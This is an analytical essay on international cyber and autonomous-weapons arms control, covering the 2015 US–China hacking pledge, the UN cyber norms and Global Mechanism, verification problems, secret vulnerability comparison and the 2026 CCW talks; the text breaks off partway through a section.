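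Hacking continued after the pledge. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. At one American technology company, intruders collected data about navigational software and packed it into files, probably to steal it. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms connected with semiconductors, though FireEye didn't see them steal anything.

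### Why the hacking fell

The pledge cannot have started a decline that was already a year old, but it may have deepened it. Chua (2017), in *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, compared FireEye's figures with other records of attacks and concluded that the pledge sped up the decline. Porter goes further, describing a rapid drop in the theft of American intellectual property to nearly zero after the pledge. FireEye's report places a sharp drop in break-ins just before Xi's visit, possibly meant to avoid bad publicity. Both accounts could be right, since thefts and break-ins are different, but the report has no separate monthly count of thefts.

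Porter's most useful evidence is about genetic research. FireEye analysts found that Chinese groups had spied on Western companies in this field before September 2015 and did so far less afterwards. Genetic testing was still a priority in China's plan for 2016 to 2020, so the decline looks more like restraint than loss of interest. However, the finding comes from an internal study, and Porter gives no figures.

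The timing of the decline in hacking fits American pressure better than it fits the pledge. The decline began around the time of the May 2014 indictment, and break-ins fell again in 2015 as the United States threatened sanctions. But the pressure may have changed who did the hacking more than it reduced the amount. Unnamed officials told The Washington Post that the indictment had shifted much of the activity from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

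Xi also had his own reasons to rein in the army's hackers. He had been campaigning against corruption since early 2013, and officers may have done some of the hacking as a sideline. Prosecutors alleged that Unit 61398 had assigned one of its men to build a "secret" database about the steel industry for a state-owned company. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the pledge because it wanted to modernise the army and reduce corruption. Xi's largest reorganisation of the army's cyber forces came at the end of December 2015, too late to explain the start of the decline, but he had begun to centralise control of cyber policy in early 2014.

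Some groups turned to targets in other countries. The security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. One group in FireEye's study appears to have stopped breaking into American organisations after 2014 and moved on to Taiwan, India and Japan, while still routing its operations through hacked American servers.

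Better concealment probably also explains part of the fall. Chinese hackers used to take whatever they could find and sort it later, which made them easy to catch. Porter accepts that FireEye may have missed quieter operations but doubts that theft on the old scale could have escaped every victim and security firm. FireEye also found no coordinated change in methods. One group replaced its tools after a report exposed them, while another attacked chemical companies with the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016.

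These causes overlap too much in time for anyone to tell how much each contributed. Most likely, Xi was already curbing the army's freelance hacking, American threats gave him a further reason, and the pledge let him gain diplomatic credit.

### The return of commercial hacking

Security companies reported new attacks on pharmaceutical firms within three weeks of the pledge. Attacks returned on a larger scale in 2017 and 2018. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, which makes satellite-positioning equipment. The indictment did not accuse the Chinese government of directing them, so it did not by itself show that Beijing had broken the pledge.

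A year later Rob Joyce of the NSA said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He added that attacks had nevertheless dropped "dramatically" since 2015 (Bing, *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*). China's foreign ministry replied that the accusations had no factual basis.

The strongest public case came in December 2018, when prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to the Ministry of State Security. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said their alleged conduct violated the 2015 commitment. Their group, APT10, had broken into companies that store and manage data for other firms, and through them reached clients in at least a dozen countries. One such break-in can expose many victims, so there may be a great deal of theft even when few break-ins are counted. Britain also accused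 China of breaking its promises to London and the G20, The Jakarta Post reported in *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

Some indictments from that period concern conduct that predates the pledge, so they are not evidence of a breach. In October 2018 prosecutors charged Chinese intelligence officers and hackers with trying to steal jet-engine technology from 13 companies, but The Washington Times (2018) dates the alleged conduct to between January 2010 and May 2015.

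Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of commercial hacking. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and the lull may have lasted only while it moved the work from the army's noisy hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have decided during the trade war with the Trump administration that it had little left to gain from complying.

The second explanation is easier to see with some arithmetic. Let B be what a state gains by stealing and S the cost of being punished. If p is the chance of punishment when it steals and q the chance when it complies, complying pays only if

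(p − q) × S > B.

Suppose B is 3, S is 10 and p is 60 per cent. If q is 10 per cent, the left side is 5 and the state complies. If q rises to 40 per cent, the left side falls to 2 and the state steals. These numbers are invented, but a state does have less reason to keep a promise backed by sanctions if the sanctions are likely to come anyway. In March 2018 President Trump ordered action on tariffs in a memorandum published in the Federal Register (2018). Hacking was only one of several grounds for the action, and China could not have removed the other grounds by keeping the pledge. China still had some reason to comply, because Washington made ending state hacking of commercial networks a condition for easing the trade war.

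American accusations continued. In July 2020 prosecutors charged two more hackers whom they linked to the ministry with stealing business secrets and targeting COVID-19 research. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* describes them as also working for personal profit, and the word "knowingly" leaves such mixed cases unresolved. In October 2023 the intelligence chiefs of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand accused China of stealing intellectual property. The suspected Chinese breaches of US agencies in 2026 look like state espionage, which the pledge never covered. Trump responded that each country spies on the other, in effect applying Obama's distinction.

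### Checking without inspectors

The pledge avoided the conflict between inspection and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Victims and their security firms collected the evidence on their own networks, so China did not have to let inspectors in or reveal anything about its forces.

This worked because commercial hacking used to involve many break-ins. Suppose security firms have a 5 per cent chance of detecting each break-in, independently of the others. A campaign of 100 break-ins then has a 99 per cent chance of being exposed at least once, while a campaign of five has a 23 per cent chance. Repetition also helps with attribution. Porter points out that groups reuse tools, servers and people from one victim to the next, so investigators can recognise a group over time even when a single incident is ambiguous. The method is much weaker against a few careful operations, and Chinese hacking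 seems to have moved towards those.

Late detection was also tolerable. A company may lose a market because of a stolen design, but its government usually has months or years to respond before the loss affects national security.

Porter thinks private firms should inform governments and leave enforcement to them, because the decision to accuse another state is political. He also argues that published trends can help an agreement survive. If everyone knows that hacking has fallen overall, one doubtful incident is less likely to dominate the debate. But Beijing has little reason to accept the findings of an American company whose customers include American firms, and Washington would probably feel the same about a Chinese one.

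Similar checks could support a ban on cyberattacks that disrupt hospitals or power grids, since the victims would know at once that something was wrong, though they might not know who was responsible. A ban on preparing such attacks would be harder to check. Porter notes that when hackers turn up in an energy company's network, investigators often can't tell whether they are spying or preparing to shut it down.

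Outside observers could do little to verify limits on what a state develops or keeps secret. A secret stock of zero-days leaves no trace on anyone else's network until someone uses it, and neither does a military AI system that a government has rushed through testing. The victims of an autonomous weapon would also struggle to tell it from a remotely piloted one.

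## United Nations rules for cyberspace and the inspection of cyber weapons

In April 2018, less than a year after WannaCry and NotPetya, Nature published Taddeo and Floridi's *Regulate Artificial Intelligence To Avert Cyber Arms Race*, which called for international rules on AI in cyber conflict. Taddeo and Floridi expected many states to use AI for cyber defence by the end of the decade, including defences that strike back at an attacker's computers. They feared that automated responses on each side would escalate until one led to a physical attack.

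They asked states to agree on red lines between legitimate and illegitimate targets, and on what counts as a proportionate response. They also wanted allies to test their AI defences against each other before deploying them, and an outside authority "with teeth", such as the UN Security Council, to rule on violations, with economic or political sanctions to follow.

Taddeo and Floridi also thought that AI would make deterrence possible, because software could find the source of an attack and neutralise it without knowing who was behind it. This is the weakest part of their argument because, as they acknowledge, attackers often work through computers they have hijacked. If an attack comes through a hospital's server, disabling the source means disabling that server. This risk is a good reason to want red lines for automated defence, but there is little reason to expect such defence to deter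 attackers, who can move to another server.

Allies do hold exercises of the kind proposed. A NATO-accredited centre in Estonia runs one every year. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest between seven AI systems in 2016 and later ran another that ended in 2025. But governments have not agreed to require such tests before deployment, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy listed test and evaluation among possible obstacles.

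There is still no authority that can enforce rules on states in cyberspace. The Security Council was never likely to fill that role, because the United States, Russia and China can each veto its decisions. Taddeo and Floridi wanted the EU to enforce rules within its own remit. Without a common authority, states punish those they hold responsible. In mid-July 2026 the European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on nine people and four organisations from Russia over alleged attacks on EU countries and Ukraine, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* ("The Global Mechanism in action"). Russia called the accusations fabricated, and no neutral body could settle the dispute.

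### The eleven norms of 2015

The United Nations has come closest to meeting the request for red lines. Cyber security has been on its agenda since Russia introduced a draft resolution in 1998, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* (ICT is information and communications technology). In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms.

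The norm closest to a red line concerns critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. States should not conduct or knowingly support cyber operations that intentionally damage it "contrary to [their] obligations under international law". This doesn't put every power station off limits, because the law of armed conflict sometimes permits an attack on one that supplies an enemy's forces. A state whose program spreads further than planned can also claim that the damage wasn't intentional.

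Another norm protects computer emergency response teams, the specialists who help organisations recover from attacks. States should not attack another country's teams or use their own to carry out attacks. Under a third norm, states should encourage responsible reporting of software flaws. This norm is too weak to stop an intelligence agency from keeping a flaw secret, as American agencies still may under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

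In a resolution of 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia denies the charges. If they are right, Russia broke the most important of the norms it had helped to write.

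### From breakdown to a permanent body

The next group of experts failed to agree on a report in 2017. The United States wanted to base rules for cyberspace on existing law about self-defence, armed conflict and state responsibility. Taddeo and Floridi report that Cuba, Russia and China objected that this would "militarize" cyberspace. If the law of self-defence applies, a serious enough cyberattack may justify a military response, and a state that expects others to accuse it of such an attack may see that as a threat.

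For the next few years the UN had two competing forums. Russia sponsored a working group open to every member state, and the United States sponsored another small group of experts. Both groups reached consensus in 2021. The experts, who included Russians and Chinese, accepted that humanitarian law applies to cyber operations during armed conflict. This settled part of the 2017 dispute, but not how the law applies to a particular attack.

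The rivalry between forums continued. In 2020 a committee of the General Assembly voted 92 to 52, with 24 abstentions, to keep a draft resolution's paragraph setting up a second working group from 2021. According to the United Nations record, Malaysia remarked that this draft competed with another before the committee. In 2023 Russia opposed a Western-backed "programme of action", arguing that it was meant to undermine the working group, according to a later United Nations record.

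The working group nonetheless adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, after four years of talks. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, regards its agreement on a permanent body as a major outcome, but notes that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the effort to write norms. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes last-minute edits and deep divisions before the agreement. The new body, the Global Mechanism, replaced a series of temporary ones. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six rounds of expert groups since 2004 and two of the working group.

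### The first plenary

The Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. At its organisational session in March 2026, Russia disputed the nomination of the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, within minutes, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. interface's *From launch to delivery* explains that states fight over such details because the body is permanent, and the procedures they settle now will shape its work for years.

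The first substantive plenary took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. States adopted the agenda for 2026 and 2027 without objection, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. López named diplomats from Australia and Egypt to lead a thematic group on threats to critical infrastructure, and diplomats from Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead one on helping countries protect it. Nicaragua and Venezuela argued that all member states should have chosen the leaders. The groups' first meetings are due from 7 to 11 December, according to Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights organisation.

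France, Japan and Brazil were among the countries that said AI makes attacks faster and easier for people with few resources. Delegations also wanted to avoid duplicating other UN talks on AI. That is sensible, but it could leave no obvious forum for discussing AI that runs a state's cyber defences, the subject of Taddeo and Floridi's appeal.

The most bitter procedural dispute was over which non-governmental organisations could take part. States blocked 50 of the 92 that applied. Russia objected to 43 of those 50, according to Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*. A single state can block an organisation without giving a reason, and the organisation cannot appeal. López could consult the objecting states informally for up to three months but could not overrule them. Hakmeh and Kaspar have a stake in the dispute because states blocked both their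 organisations, including Global Partners Digital.

Russia says that participants should be objective and that some applicants had made politicised assessments. Kommersant reports that European countries blocked some Russian organisations. Both sides therefore used the same rule to block organisations, though in very different numbers.

The exclusions matter for checking compliance as well as for fairness. The best public evidence about the US-China pledge came from security companies, and few governments can see as much as those companies see on their customers' networks. Hakmeh and Kaspar point out that rich countries can consult such experts at home, while poorer ones depend more on meeting them at the UN. Blocked organisations may still submit papers and speak in the thematic groups, but they have no seat where states negotiate the text.

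### Why Russia wants a treaty

Russia and several other states want new cyber rules to be legally binding, while most Western states, led by the United States, want them to remain voluntary. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account of the July session, puts binding agreements first among Moscow's priorities. Russia takes nearly the opposite position on autonomous weapons, arguing that existing law is enough. This suggests that its support for a treaty depends on what the treaty would restrict.

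Russia argues that the West is arming. In July, its delegate Alexander Radovitsky complained that some states now openly include offensive cyber operations in their doctrines, abandoning an old UN consensus. He also accused large technology companies of presenting themselves as neutral while working for armies and intelligence services, and warned that manufacturers build hidden functions into products, citing the pagers that exploded in Lebanon in 2024.

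China made similar complaints about one unnamed country, plainly the United States. The Chinese delegate accused that country of building AI into its strategy for offensive operations and drawing technology companies into them. He also objected to Western states discussing the abilities of the most advanced AI models in a small group.

Some of what Russia and China say is accurate. American strategy does emphasise offence, and the Pentagon has sought AI models that it can use for any lawful purpose. But Russia and China are unreliable sources on an arms race in which they also take part. EU members accused Russia by name of aggressive operations against them. The American delegate promised to name countries that threaten cyberspace and started with Iran.

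Western governments have two main worries about a treaty. One is that Russia and China would sign it and ignore it, while democracies would find it harder to cheat because courts, legislatures and a free press watch them. The other is how a treaty would define "information security". A Russian draft convention of 2011 listed psychological campaigns meant to destabilise another country's society among the main threats. Such a rule could cover foreign news and support for dissidents as well as malicious software. According to interface, one camp has a state-centred, authoritarian vision of cyberspace, and the other has a Western vision of an open, rules-based cyberspace. Russia would be unlikely to accept the first description.

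Russia, in turn, suspects that if norms are voluntary and the West has the best intelligence and most of the leading security firms, Western governments will in practice decide who has broken the norms and impose sanctions accordingly. A treaty could give the accused a procedure, but it would not make evidence easier to obtain, and without a way to check compliance it would not reduce either side's suspicion.

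The argument resumed in October 2026 in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In July López had announced that El Salvador would present a resolution there on the plenary. Russia submitted its own draft, which favoured a binding treaty centred on national sovereignty, according to the Senegalese news site PressAfrik. France replied that Russia's conduct was incompatible with the principles it was advocating. Ukraine accused Moscow of trying to control the mechanism from outside after failing to do so from inside. Australia supported the critics, and Iran took a milder line. Russia described its text as neutral and faithful to earlier UN work. Such resolutions are only recommendations, so a majority vote cannot bind the states that oppose them. It can still give supporters of a treaty something to cite in a body where consensus is out of reach.

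### A binding treaty about crime

States have negotiated one binding cyber agreement at the UN, the Convention against Cybercrime. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and governments began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. States that join must criminalize certain acts and help each other investigate them and obtain electronic evidence. The convention deals with offenders such as ransomware gangs, but it doesn't limit what a country's army or intelligence services may do to another country's computers.

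Requiring governments to investigate criminal gangs at another state's request could help a little, since states sometimes use such gangs as proxies and would find it harder to shelter them. But a state that employs a gang would also be responsible for arresting its members, and would have little reason to do so.

The convention's early history gives Western governments more reason for caution. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that members failed in January 2026 to agree on rules of procedure, partly over the role of non-governmental groups. Several governments are proposing to extend the treaty before anyone has seen how it works. China proposes making it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI, and Russia's much longer list includes extremism and offences involving historical content. The EU,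 Norway and Britain first want evidence of a gap in existing law. A treaty on how states behave in cyberspace might also attract proposals to police speech.

### Four reasons there is no cyber arms treaty

Even if Russia and the United States trusted each other's motives and agreed on a definition, each would still have to check what the other had. *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018), written from the US Army's cyber institute at West Point, gives four reasons why traditional arms control does not carry over to cyberspace.

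States cannot measure each other's strength in cyber weapons. Inspectors can count warheads, but a program has no fixed quantity, and its owner can recreate it after "destroying" it. Many cyber weapons also work against only one particular system, so a state with ten may be weaker than a state with one. The skill of a country's hackers is easier to judge, but nobody knows how to write a limit on skill. This is a strong argument against numerical ceilings like those in New START. It is weaker against a complete ban, because states that are forbidden to have a weapon don't need to compare their stocks of it.

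The second reason is uncertainty about what the technology will do. Nuclear innovations took years and rivals could often see them coming, so they had time to adjust a treaty or start a matching programme. Borghard and Lonergan thought that a cyber agreement could be out of date "before the ink has even had time to dry". AI progress since then supports them. In 2025, AI models improved enormously on Irregular's hacking tests within a few months, far less time than it takes to negotiate a treaty.

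Monitoring is the third obstacle and the hardest to overcome. People can write malicious software almost anywhere, so an inspector would need access to all of a government's networks, and no government would allow that. If State B admitted a team from State A and the team found a tool that exploits an unknown flaw in a common make of router, State A could repair its own routers so that the tool no longer worked against them. A could also use the same flaw against B until B repaired its routers. The team would also have seen which software B's ministries run and which repairs they have missed. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, almost anything that helps A catch cheating also improves the outcome A could expect from a conflict, so there may be no level of inspection that both sides can accept.

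Satellites could watch missile silos from a distance. The cyber equivalent is to break into the other side's networks and inspect them. An intruder verifying a treaty behaves much like one preparing an attack, because both need to get in unnoticed, map the network and keep a way back in.

A state that discovers an intrusion may have good reason to treat it as an attack. Suppose that a state finds foreign software in its air-defence network and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the intruder is only looking. If it waited and the intruder attacked, it would lose 100 points. Responding immediately would prevent an attack, but the state would lose 5 points through needless escalation if the intruder was harmless. On average, it would lose 10 points by waiting and 4.5 by responding, so it does better to respond even though the intruder is probably harmless. The numbers are invented, but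 the result holds whenever an attack would be much worse than a false alarm. A treaty could permit such intrusions for verification, but a real attacker could then claim to be carrying out an inspection.

The last reason is that enforcement is difficult. The injured state has to identify the violator with enough confidence to act, then persuade the treaty's other members, some of which are much less able to check the claim. It may discover the violation long afterward, when punishment deters less. It may also lack the access it needs to respond in kind, and a physical or economic response to purely virtual damage can look excessive.

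Borghard and Lonergan somewhat overstate this last difficulty. American charges and threats of sanctions probably contributed to the fall in Chinese commercial hacking. Such responses outside cyberspace can work when the violation is theft and the victim has months to prepare them, but they would be much less useful against an operation that disabled air defences on the first night of a war.

They conclude that rivals can still cooperate through confidence-building measures. The UN has since made some progress on these measures. It runs a directory of officials whom governments can contact during an incident, and the July plenary discussed it at length. A phone call may prevent a misunderstanding like the one in the example if the caller tells the truth.

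### What specialists told researchers

*Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, 2023), based on interviews with specialists by researchers in Germany, found the same difficulties with defining cyber weapons, verifying limits on them and attributing attacks. The interviewees also pointed to dual use, the spread of tools, rapid technical change and the large role of private companies. The interviews were open-ended and qualitative, so they are better evidence of which arguments specialists make than of how many accept each one.

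The interviewers asked whether the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its lists of chemicals, its inspectors and its ban based on purpose, could serve as a model for rules on cyber weapons. One specialist said that a military chemical programme needs hundreds or thousands of tonnes of material and a plant to put it into munitions, while "on the cyber side it could literally be one laptop". Lists would work no better, because the techniques for finding a flaw in one's own systems are much the same as those for finding one in an enemy's.

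Interviewees disagreed about the criterion of purpose. One saw no other way to write a prohibition for cyberspace, but admitted that purpose is always hard to determine. Another thought the criterion useless unless investigators can find out who is behind an attack. A chemical inspector can at least compare a factory's stocks with the amounts its peaceful business would need, but there is no such quantity for a hacking tool.

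Summarizing the findings in Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?*, Pleil said that specialists see no chance for verification, mainly because it would have to be so intrusive, and that neither control of cyber weapons nor any other regulation of the technology will work. She recommends banning certain actions instead. ESMT Berlin (2024), the business school where Pleil worked, also lists a lack of political will among the main obstacles. One interviewee predicted that governments would not give up the military and intelligence advantages they get from these tools. On that view, governments may be using the difficulty of verification mainly as an excuse, so better verification might not persuade them to accept controls.

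### Restricting acts and targets

A ban on certain acts avoids the need to define a weapon or count stockpiles, and it would not go out of date when the tools changed. States could agree not to disrupt hospitals, for instance, whatever software they used. One specialist whom Reinhold and colleagues interviewed thought the realistic option was for all the countries with serious capabilities to agree on acceptable targets. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* also favours regulating behaviour and outcomes, through several narrow agreements instead of one broad one.

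The UN norms already take this form, so there is some experience to judge by. The attack on Ukraine's grid shows that people notice a violation. Customers lost power within minutes, and investigators later worked out how. Attribution took far longer, and American prosecutors did not bring charges until 2020, almost five years after the blackout.

A more serious weakness is how quickly a state could break the rules. A rule against switching off a power grid leaves a state free to break into the grid's computers and wait. In February 2024, American agencies reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years. They believed it was preparing to disrupt those networks in a crisis, which China denied. A state with such access could break the rule within minutes of deciding to. The victim would have no time to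 respond before the damage, and its only protection would be the attacker's fear of retaliation.

States could close this gap for a few targets by banning entry as well as damage, so that the intruder's purpose would no longer matter. Any software planted by a foreign state in a hospital network or an emergency call system would be a violation, and the victim could prove it without waiting for harm, though it would still have to show who was responsible. States would lose some intelligence under such a ban. The loss would be small for hospitals but large for the networks that control nuclear weapons, where an intrusion is most likely to cause panic but where each side also most wants warning of an attack.

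Attribution might improve if it came from a source both sides could accept. Some experts have proposed an international consortium of non-governmental specialists who would investigate attacks using a common, published method. The Stimson Center observes that the idea has gained little political support. The specialists would presumably come from the kinds of universities, companies and research institutes that Russia kept out of the Global Mechanism. An interviewee in the German study stressed that any such body would need political as well as technical credibility, and a consortium of mostly Western firms would struggle to get it.

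States can also restrict sales based on how the buyer is likely to act. The Stimson Center treats the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty as a possible model. Before approving an export of conventional weapons, a member must consider whether the buyer would use them for atrocities or attacks on civilians, and must refuse if so. Exporters of commercial spyware could face the same duty. That duty would cover companies that sell intrusion tools openly, but not copies of a program like ARTEX that people pass to one another. The treaty has no enforcement mechanism of its own. Russia and India have not joined, and the United States withdrew its signature in 2019.

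In both world wars, rules about targets broke down once each side saw the other's civilian economy as part of the war effort. A ban on disrupting hospitals may well hold in peacetime, when a state gains little by breaking it. A ban on disrupting electricity would be hardest to maintain in wartime, because armies use electricity too.

### Comparing secret stocks of flaws

The second workaround deals with the weapons themselves, but without inspectors. Rivals probably hold some of the same zero-days, since they search the same widely used software. If they knew which flaws they shared, both might prefer to have those repaired, because a shared flaw gives neither side an exclusive advantage and leaves both open to attack. But neither can ask about a flaw without revealing it. Reinhold, whose doctoral thesis, *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (2023), concerns technical measures for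 cyber arms control, worked with colleagues on a cryptographic system for comparing the two sides' flaws in secret.

A simple version of the idea needs only multiplication and remainders. The two states agree on a way to turn the description of any flaw into a number, and each chooses a secret key. To disguise a flaw, a state multiplies its number by itself as many times as the key indicates, divides by an agreed prime number and keeps only the remainder. The states swap their disguised numbers, and each applies its own key to the numbers it receives and returns the results in the same order. The result is the same whichever key is applied first, so a flaw that both states hold ends up as the same number on both lists.

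Say that the prime is 47, State A's key is 5 and State B's key is 3. A holds flaws 2 and 7, and B holds flaws 7 and 4.

| Flaw | Holder | After the holder's key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 32 | 9 |
| 7 | A | 28 | 3 |
| 7 | B | 14 | 3 |
| 4 | B | 17 | 34 |

A works out 2⁵ = 32 for flaw 2 and sends it to B, which works out 32³ = 32,768. Dividing that by 47 leaves a remainder of 9. When the states compare the last column, only the number 3 appears on both lists. Each can trace it to flaw 7 on its own list, and they report that flaw to the software's maker. A has seen B's other flaw only as 17 and 34 and would need B's key to turn those back into 4. A could try every key with a prime as small as 47, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes that impractical.

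This avoids much of the trouble with inspection. Neither state opens its networks, and flaws that only one of them holds stay secret. Each can also confirm the outcome, because the maker publishes a repair and either state can report the flaw if the other delays. American officials deciding whether to disclose a flaw would also learn from a match that one rival already has it.

The method cannot reveal what a state leaves out. If A holds 20 flaws and B holds 15, they might have four in common. If B then enters only ten of its 15 into the comparison, chosen without knowing which ones A has, the states will find between two and three matches on average. A cannot tell that any are missing, because it never knew that the two shared four. B would naturally hold back the flaws it valued most. The comparison therefore cannot verify a limit on how many flaws a state holds, and it does nothing about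 flaws that only one side has found or that either finds the next day.

Matching flaws this way also offers new ways to cheat. A state could enter a flaw that it only suspects, and a match would confirm both that the flaw exists and that its rival has it. The state could then attack before the flaw was repaired. Cryptographers have begun to build proofs that someone holds a working attack without revealing it, which could prevent states from submitting guesses. Both sides would also need to describe each flaw in exactly the same way, since any difference produces an unrelated number and hides the match.

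It is unknown how much two intelligence agencies' stocks of secret flaws overlap. Ablon and Bogart's study of a private stock suggests an overlap of about one flaw in 20 after a year, but the figure for two agencies could be higher or lower. The overlap would probably grow if both agencies used similar AI models to search the same programs, and each comparison of their stocks would then remove more flaws. Comparing stocks would still not prevent attacks that need no secret flaw, such as WannaCry and NotPetya.

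## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. As in the UN's cyber talks, one state can block a decision. About 100 countries want binding rules from the talks, but the United States, Russia and Israel do not. In November 2026 the convention's 128 members agreed to work for two more years on an instrument that may or may not be binding.

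### From expert meetings to an agreed text

The CCW's restrictions are in separate protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays can't detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A majority of members can call a conference to consider another protocol, but in practice they adopt one only by consensus. The main military powers are willing to take part partly because this gives each of them a veto.

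The first meetings, from 2014 to 2016, were informal. Members then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all of them. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon. At the 2021 review conference, members could not agree to negotiate new rules. In 2023 they told the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), but did not decide what kind of instrument it would be.

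The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it during 30 days of formal meetings spread over three years. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This covers a drone that searches a road for lorries and attacks them, whether or not it uses AI. It probably doesn't cover a pressure mine, which reacts to weight without identifying a target.

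On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a final text by consensus. States agreed for the first time on a description of these weapons, and accepted that complying with the law of armed conflict requires "control and human judgment". They also gave up a lot, as diplomats explained the next week at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil complained that the final text, unlike every earlier version, did not call for the weapons to be reliable and predictable and for their use to be traceable. Norway regretted the loss of a rule that a person must authorise any significant change to a weapon's mission or targets. Austria blamed a few delegations that had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

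### The vote in New York

Supporters of a treaty had meanwhile gone to the UN General Assembly because it decides by majority (Arms Control Association). In December 2023, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which was non-binding, with Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voting against it (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The next two resolutions passed by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024) and by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

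In 2025 the Assembly's First Committee asked the Geneva group to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). On 29 October 2026 the committee went further and called for negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

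Support has stayed about as high, but the opponents are now more influential. The United States did not oppose the 2023 resolution or abstain on it. Three weeks after the 2026 vote in New York, fewer countries backed binding rules in Geneva than had voted for negotiations, partly because only 128 states belong to the convention.

### Six days in November

Khaama Press reports that before the review conference opened on 16 November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Campaigners wanted the negotiations completed in a year. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule. According to Excélsior, the United States had proposed a five-year process leading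 to a non-binding instrument.

Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that Russia objected to the rules of procedure and the conference had to cancel some formal meetings. Excélsior had described this procedural fight beforehand as an attempt to stop the European Union from condemning the war in Ukraine at the conference. Members did not get as far as reviewing how well they were carrying out the existing protocols. They reached a deal on autonomous weapons after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

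Under the new mandate, the expert group is to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said afterwards that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The instrument is to address the application and implementation of humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures (Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). In 2028 the group is to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

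Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", according to Anews, although the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the result "pushing the can down the road for two more years" in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

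The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group must now draft an instrument, not just its elements. The mandate leaves the instrument's legal form open, but the talks could still produce a binding one. In 2002 CCW members began negotiating on explosives left behind after wars without specifying that the result had to be binding, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. But a major power has much less to lose from clearing old shells than from giving up a weapon it is developing, and any member can still block a protocol in 2028.

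### The treaty most supporters want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the recognised guardian of humanitarian law, has made the most developed proposal. It wants states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and limit the rest.

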